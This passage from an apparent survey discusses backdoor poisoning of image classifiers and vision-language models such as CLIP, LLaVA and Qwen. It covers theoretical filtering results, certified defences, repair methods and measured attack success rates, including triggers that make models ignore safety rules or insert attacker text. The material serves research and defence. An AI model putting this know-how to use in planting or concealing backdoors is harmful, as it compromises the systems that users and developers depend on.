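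Two further theorems connect robustness to filtering, the removal of poisoned images before training. In one direction, if a filter keeps nearly all the clean images and removes enough of the poisoned ones, minimising the robust loss on the remaining images gives a classifier that also resists the triggers in F on new images. The proof holds when up to a third of the training set is poisoned.

The other direction turns a robust training method into a filter:

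1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Use each classifier to label the other half, and delete every image on which it disagrees with the given label.

A robust classifier still recognises a frog when the image contains the trigger. This conflicts with the attacker's label, so the procedure deletes the image. This proof holds when up to a sixth of the data is poisoned, and it requires a training method that tolerates twice the actual share. Manoj and Blum regard that gap between the two theorems as a limitation of their analysis. The equivalence concerns the amount of data required, and it extends to computing time only if the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as is possible for linear classifiers with suitable sets of triggers.

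This suggests testing methods such as AugMix by training two networks with the method on separate halves of a poisoned dataset. If the networks failed to flag each other's mislabelled triggered images, the method would not have produced the robustness that the theorem describes.

### Which assumptions hold for deep networks

| Assumption | Where it matters | Deep networks on natural images |
|---|---|---|
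| There are two classes, each with at least 2% of the images | throughout | Fails as stated; ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes |
| Some classifier in the family is always right | throughout | Doubtful, because some photographs are ambiguous or wrongly labelled |
| Clean training and test images are random draws from the same source | throughout | Roughly true of ordinary test sets, but not of corrupted ones |
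| The trigger leaves the true label unchanged | throughout | Usually true of small patches and faint patterns |
| The attacker alters random images from the other class and changes their labels | attack and detection theorems | True of many dirty-label attacks, but not of clean-label ones |
| The attacker knows the data source and the true classifier | general attack theorem | Usually false, although simple triggers often work without this knowledge |
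| Training finds a classifier with the fewest possible training errors | attack theorems | Often roughly true of large networks |
| There is plenty of data relative to the VC dimension, including that of the robust loss | attack, detection and filtering theorems | Fails |
| Ordinary images leave some directions completely unused | linear attack | Fails strictly, since noise and texture vary in almost every direction |
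| The defender knows every possible trigger | detection and filtering theorems | Fails |
| The defender can find the lowest robust loss exactly | detection theorem | Fails; adversarial training only approximates it |
| Poison makes up at most a third or a sixth of the data | filtering theorems | True of most experiments |

The most serious failure is that deep networks often perform well without as much data as VC theory requires. The theory predicts good performance on new images only when there is much more data than the model family is flexible enough to fit. Manoj and Blum state that, for this reason, their detection result does not automatically cover deep networks.

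Głuch and colleagues make the same point about standard learning theory. They also prove that tasks with bounded VC dimension allow defences even against attackers with unlimited computing power. This does not contradict the attacks described above, because the defender in their proof trains on clean data and may reject suspicious inputs.

The theory still plausibly explains why backdoors are so easy to plant. Large networks can memorise even random labels, so they probably have ample capacity to learn a trigger. The reassuring theorem requires zero capacity, so it is unlikely to apply to them, and the detection theorem depends on several of the assumptions that fail.

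### Guarantees from noisy training data

Ordinary randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a test image and takes the most common label, which cannot change if someone alters the image by less than a computed radius. Because the method takes the trained model as given, it may certify the attacker's label if the model has a backdoor and the image already carries the trigger. Grosse and colleagues found that noise rarely changes predictions on triggered images, which makes this a practical concern. If a clean image is certified, however, adding a trigger smaller than the radius cannot change its label, even if the model has a backdoor.

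Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply the same idea to the training set. Their method makes N copies of the possibly poisoned data, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image in each copy, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. If the attacker put the same trigger δ on r training images, the vote on a triggered test image is the same as it would be without the trigger in the training data, provided that

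‖δ‖ < σ / (2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes and σ is the strength of the noise. The method estimates p_A, a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, and p_B, an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts these shares into distances on a normal curve. A larger majority or stronger noise increases the radius, but stronger noise also makes the models less accurate. Because the estimates come from a finite number of models, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

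The guarantee covers the trigger in the training images but not their wrong labels. It compares the poisoned data with the same data with the trigger removed, and both keep the attacker's labels. A certified prediction can therefore be wrong, so Weber and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of predictions that are both certified and correct.

The ranges below cover three triggers, each with a size of 0.1: a one-pixel trigger, a four-pixel trigger and a blended noise pattern. The last two columns include only triggered images on which the attack had fooled an ordinary model. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

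| Dataset | Models trained | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, RAB | Correct with trigger, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7% to 92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6% to 41.2% | 23.1% to 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.4% to 60.5% | 56.7% to 56.8% | 42.8% to 42.9% | 24.1% to 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93.0% to 94.8% | 91.5% to 91.8% | 29.9% to 38.6% | 9.2% to 15.9% |

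RAB lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but its guarantees are narrow. They were tested for changes of size 0.1, whereas turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.1 alters each colour value by only about 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The triggers in most of the experiments described earlier were far larger.

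The certified radius also shrinks as the number of poisoned images, r, grows. Even if all 1,000 CIFAR-10 models agreed, the formula would give a radius of about 0.49/√r, which covers a trigger of size 0.1 on at most about 24 images, or 0.05% of the full CIFAR-10 training set. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on only 0.1% of that set, or 50 images, which made it practical to produce 1,000 models. The certificate does not cover any poison in the pretraining data.

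Activation clustering, which filters suspicious training images, classified more triggered images correctly than RAB on MNIST and ImageNette, but it offers no guarantee. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by its most similar training examples, Weber and colleagues can compute the vote exactly without training many models. But these classifiers handle raw images poorly, and their certified accuracy was below 2% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

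Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, randomise the training labels as well as the training images and the test image. Their guarantee holds up to a certain number of altered pixels and labels, however large each alteration is. They trained 10,000 small networks on randomised versions of 100 black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7. The networks' majority vote was certifiably correct on 36% of test images when the attacker could alter at most two pixels or labels in total.

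Even the smallest dirty-label backdoor exceeds that limit because it needs three changes: one pixel and one label in the training set, and one pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues conclude that certification against backdoors is possible in theory but that the smoothing methods of the time had limited effectiveness.

These guarantees come from the vote over many models, so they don't cover single networks trained with noise, such as those Gao and colleagues tested.

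### Guarantees that count poisoned images

A certificate can also hold for a limited number of poisoned images instead of a limited trigger size. Deep partition aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi that Weber and colleagues mention, divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies images by vote. A poisoned image can affect only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote. If 160 of 250 models vote for "frog" and 70 for "bird", each poisoned image can reduce the lead of 90 by at most two, so 44 of them cannot change the result, whatever their trigger or labels. But poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-10's training set means 250 images, enough to affect every model in this invented example.

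Differential privacy leads to a similar guarantee. It is a property of a randomised procedure M whose results depend very little on any one training example. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set U of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ U] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ U] + δ

The numbers ε and δ limit how much the results can depend on one example, and smaller values give a stronger guarantee. Borgnia and colleagues prove that blending k images with mixup before adding Laplace noise makes ε at least k times smaller than the noise alone would. Mixup, which was designed to improve ordinary accuracy, therefore has a provable benefit against poisoning, although the proof requires the added noise.

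The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned images grows. Suppose δ is zero, noise alone gives ε = 0.1, and a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of giving the attacker's label to a particular image. Ten poisoned examples can multiply that chance by at most e¹, or about 2.7. Four-way mixup reduces ε to 0.025 and the factor to about 1.3. With 250 poisoned examples, the factor exceeds 500 even with mixup, which puts the upper bound above 100%, so it no longer limits the attack's success rate.

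## Large image-text models: robust to shift, open to backdoors

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to recognise objects from 400 million captioned images from the web. It was unusually accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image, and the gain came from its training data rather than from a method like AugMix or adversarial training. Researchers have also planted backdoors in CLIP and its successors, but they have rarely studied robustness to shift and resistance to backdoors in the same experiment.

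### Matching images with captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. For a batch of N pairs, let uⱼ and vⱼ be the embeddings of the j-th image and caption, scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss is

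L = −(1/2N) Σⱼ [ log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uⱼ·vₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ·vⱼ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for an image, and the second how well it picks the right image for a caption. The temperature τ controls how sharply the model separates similar candidates. Suppose a batch has two captions and τ is 0.1. If an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other, the right caption gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%.

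To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the class whose caption is closest to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes CLIP as the first technique with significant effective robustness (higher accuracy on shifted data than clean accuracy predicts) on ImageNetV2. Some of this robustness may come from having seen similar images in training, since web collections contain so many kinds of picture. The LAION-C paper makes this argument about corruptions.

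### How few poisoned pairs were enough

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. They added a patch covering about 0.5% of the picture to 300 images, or 0.01% of the set, and gave those images captions that mentioned the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) in zero-shot classification was about 50%. Attacks that aimed to make a model misclassify one particular image needed only three poisoned pairs to succeed in 40% of attempts.

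In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) reached an ASR of 95% on the same dataset with only 75 poisoned pairs. They trained for 64 passes through the data instead of 30 and used much smaller batches, which may explain part of the gap. The number of pairs an attacker needs appears to depend on how the model is trained.

Carlini and Terzis contrast their 0.01% poisoning rate with the roughly 1% that earlier clean-label attacks on labelled datasets required. This comparison may make CLIP look more fragile than it is, because their attack changed the captions, which is closer to dirty-label poisoning. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack on an ordinary face-recognition network also needed only about 0.01%. CLIP differs more clearly in how easily an attacker can tamper with its training data, since anyone can put a captioned picture on the web and nobody reviews the collection by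 hand.

Adding clean data did little to weaken the backdoor. To save computing time, Carlini and Terzis measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the embeddings of unrelated images became once both carried the patch. In one backdoored model, the similarity rose from about 0.1 without the patch to 0.78 with it. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set held 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened only when the training set grew beyond a million pairs. This is broadly what one would expect from Manoj and Blum's attack theorem.

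### Repair by fine-tuning

Training a model like CLIP again from scratch is expensive, so most defences fine-tune the poisoned model on a much smaller set of clean pairs. CleanCLIP adds a second term to the usual loss:

L_CleanCLIP = λ₁ L + λ₂ L_SS

L_SS is a self-supervised loss that moves the embedding of each image towards that of an augmented copy and does the same for each caption. It never compares images with captions. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor in CLIP is a false link between a pattern in images and a word in captions, and that learning about images and text separately would weaken that link.

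They poisoned 1,500 of the 3 million pairs and repaired the models with 100,000 clean ones. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

| Attack | Poisoned CLIP | Fine-tuned with the usual loss | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.06% / 99.94% | 18.49% / 99.8% | 18.10% / 10.46% |
| Blended | 18.33% / 99.45% | 17.83% / 99.0% | 18.14% / 9.8% |
| WaNet | 18.83% / 99.17% | 17.87% / 98.0% | 18.69% / 0.1% |
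| Clean-label patch | 19.33% / 83.58% | 18.43% / 70.12% | 18.99% / 11.08% |

Clean pairs alone barely affected the backdoors, but the self-supervised term removed most of their effect with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy was already low because 3 million pairs are few for CLIP, so Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's own model by fine-tuning it. CleanCLIP reduced that model's ASR from 94.6% to 17% and its accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

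*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on clean data lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 84.4% to 64.6% in versions of CLIP that users had adapted by learning new prompts. Fine-tuning with random perturbations, used as a control for the method's reconstructed triggers, lowered the rate to 52.7%. Neither treatment targeted the trigger, and both helped a little, but the backdoor still worked on most images.

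Labelled images had a much stronger effect. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 0.17%. They used a learning rate ten times higher than in their main CleanCLIP runs, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

The labelled data must also be clean, even when the encoder has no backdoor. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied users who take a pre-trained image encoder and train little more than a new final layer. They poisoned 20% of one class in the users' CIFAR-10 data but left the encoder clean. A patch trigger then worked 92.21% of the time. Six methods of filtering out poisoned images left it working between 59% and 92% of the time.

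RoCLIP, introduced by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, acts during pre-training instead. It keeps a changing pool of random captions and, at regular intervals, pairs each augmented image with the most similar caption in the pool rather than its own. If a picture of a dog contains a trigger and has a caption about bananas, it will probably be paired with a caption about dogs, at least early in training, before the model has learned the false link. Yang and colleagues report that this reduced backdoor success to 0%, with zero-shot accuracy similar to ordinary CLIP's.

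### Triggers that do not resemble the augmentations

Mintun and colleagues' work on corruptions suggested that an augmentation may only interfere with triggers that look like it. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) tested something close to this in *Perturb and Recover*. They noted that CleanCLIP and RoCLIP both rely on strong augmentations, and that earlier tests typically used random noise patterns as triggers. They replaced these with stripes, triangles or overlaid text.

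Their own repair method, PAR, pushes the model away from its poisoned state without aiming at any particular kind of trigger. Let S be the average squared distance between the embeddings that the current model and the poisoned model give to the same clean inputs. PAR minimises

L_PAR = L − ½ ( 1[S_image ≤ κ] · S_image + 1[S_text ≤ κ] · S_text )

The loss rewards distance from the poisoned model until S passes the threshold κ, which Singh and colleagues set to 2.15. After that, only the ordinary contrastive loss L remains, and it restores accuracy. For embeddings of length 1, S equals 2 minus twice the average cosine, so at the threshold the new embeddings are on average slightly more than a right angle from the old ones. PAR also uses two mild augmentations, noise and small blank squares.

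They used the OpenAI CLIP model that has a ResNet-50 image encoder, poisoned it using 2,000 poisoned and 400,000 clean pairs, and repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs. Cells again give clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Trigger | Poisoned | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 57.5% / 99.2% | 47.4% / 75.1% | 53.0% / 14.5% | 53.3% / 6.3% |
| Patch of stripes | 57.6% / 99.8% | 48.2% / 82.0% | 53.0% / 62.3% | 53.0% / 42.4% |
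| Noise over the whole image | 57.7% / 99.4% | 47.9% / 1.5% | 53.4% / 19.5% | 53.6% / 0.0% |
| Stripes over the whole image | 57.6% / 95.6% | 47.9% / 7.0% | 53.1% / 61.8% | 53.5% / 0.1% |
| Triangles over the whole image | 57.4% / 85.7% | 47.2% / 37.1% | 52.9% / 48.7% | 52.9% / 10.3% |
| Overlaid text | 56.9% / 95.6% | 47.2% / 59.1% | 53.3% / 42.4% | 53.4% / 18.1% |
| WaNet | 57.7% / 99.2% | 47.2% / 2.0% | 52.9% / 0.0% | 54.4% / 0.0% |

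CleanCLIP's results fit the explanation well. After CleanCLIP, the noise patch still worked on 14.5% of images and the striped patch on 62.3%. The gap was similar when the noise or stripes covered the whole image. Singh and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by adding stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations. CleanCLIP then removed the backdoor triggered by stripes over the whole image but still failed against overlaid text.

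RoCLIP's results fit less well, since it failed against the noise patch yet nearly removed the backdoor triggered by stripes across the whole image. Its success seems to have depended more on whether the trigger was a patch than on whether it was noise. The comparison also puts RoCLIP at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues designed it to stop a model from learning the backdoor in the first place, and Singh and colleagues adapted it for fine-tuning.

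PAR did at least as well as CleanCLIP against every trigger in the table. After PAR, however, the striped patch still worked on 42.4% of images, even though Singh and colleagues had used that trigger to choose κ. On a CLIP model with a different image encoder, it still worked on 50.1%. Repairing that model with 250,000 computer-generated images and captions lowered that rate to 15.9% and reduced clean accuracy from 54.4% to 50.0%.

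More recent work still uses CleanCLIP and PAR as baselines. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) compares them with a defence that repaints suspicious regions of each incoming image instead of changing the model.

### Triggers when the style of the images changes

A model that is robust to distribution shift still does its ordinary job when the images look different, but a backdoor may not survive the same change. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, tested this on OpenFlamingo, a model that writes captions. They used an image generator to redraw the fine-tuning pictures in an expressionist or a realist style, poisoned 5% of the examples, and then tested the model on ordinary photographs. These are the attack success rates on COCO, a standard set of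 everyday scenes:

| Trigger | Trained on expressionist images | Trained on realist images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 7.68% | 14.32% |
| Pattern over the whole image (Blended) | 99.20% | 98.42% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 51.48% | 1.00% |
| WaNet | 0.84% | 0.86% |
| Different pattern for each image | 32.70% | 7.50% |
| Pattern optimised on the model (DualKey) | 97.36% | 39.94% |

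Without the redrawing, all the image triggers worked more than 76% of the time, though at a poisoning rate of 10%. The model's caption score fell much less, from about 87 to between 82 and 84. So the change of style weakened most of the backdoors far more than it weakened the model's ordinary ability, but it barely affected the Blended one.

The patch kept a high success rate when redrawn images made up as much as 90% of the fine-tuning set and the rest were originals. Liang and colleagues conclude that a model trained only on redrawn images fails to separate the patch from the style around it. A small share of originals apparently corrects this, so an attacker has little reason to worry about a change of style if the victim's data are mixed.

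Other attacks are designed for this kind of transfer. *MTAttack* (2025) reports triggers that keep working on datasets other than the poisoned one. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the VLOOD attack reaches high success rates with poisoned examples from a different source than the model's original training data.

There is less evidence on corrupted images. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests a detector for backdoored image encoders on noisy and compressed images. Under the heaviest JPEG compression, the detector caught slightly fewer triggered images for one encoder, but attack success did not rise, so the trigger had probably stopped working. Noise made almost no difference to the results for a backdoored CLIP encoder, and the paper attributes this to the encoder's larger input images.

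### Different models, same poison

CLIP is robust to distribution shift but can still be backdoored, so this robustness does not guarantee protection against backdoors. It might still make them harder or easier to plant. Comparing CLIP with an ImageNet classifier cannot isolate this effect, because the two also differ in data, size and training objective. A few of the comparisons described here hold the poison fixed and vary the model, but none measures both robustness and attack success on equally poisoned models.

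Carlini and Terzis varied the size of the image encoder. Poisoning never planted the backdoor in an encoder with 1 million weights, sometimes did with 5 million, and always did with 30 million. The larger models were also more accurate on clean images, so they were probably more robust to shift, since accuracy under shift usually rises with clean accuracy. If so, robustness to shift and vulnerability to backdoors increased together, most likely because a larger network has more capacity to learn both the task and the trigger.

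Bansal and colleagues kept model size and data fixed and changed the training objective. They added CleanCLIP's self-supervised term, which resembles AugMix's consistency term, during pre-training on the poisoned data. The attack success rate fell only from 99.94% to 90.72% for BadNets, from 99.45% to 99.16% for Blended, and from 99.17% to 88.42% for WaNet, but it fell from 83.58% to 0.01% for the clean-label attack. In that attack, the poisoned images matched their captions about bananas, so perhaps the network could learn the pairing without relying on the patch. Against the other three attacks, the same term worked far better as a repair after pre-training, presumably because the poisoned captions were no longer there to reinforce the link between the trigger and the target.

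Two newer vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, behaved differently in *BackdoorVLM* (2025) after each was fine-tuned with about 1% poisoned examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for two image triggers and five attacker goals.

| Effect of the trigger | Patch, LLaVA | Patch, Qwen | Blended, LLaVA | Blended, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to answer | 0.0% | 5.2% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
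| It adds the attacker's text to its answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 29.9% |
| It ignores its safety rules | 32.3% | 37.2% | 95.4% | 69.0% |
| It names the wrong thing | 17.1% | 19.9% | 70.2% | 36.3% |
| It describes a different picture | 0.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 72.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL resisted the Blended trigger better for every goal. It also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images among the 13 models in Bench-C. This is the most favourable hint that robustness to corruption and resistance to backdoors might go together, but it is weak. The two models differ in almost every component, the patch trigger worked slightly better on Qwen for four of the five goals, and triggers hidden in the question made both models refuse to answer almost every time.

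*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) suggests the opposite. The attack's trigger is a mismatch between picture and text. When the researchers planted the backdoor by altering one of the two and tested it by altering the other, attack success fell less in Qwen2-VL, an earlier member of the same family, than in LLaVA and Llama Vision. They suggest that Qwen2-VL connects images and text more effectively, which would also let the backdoor transfer between them.
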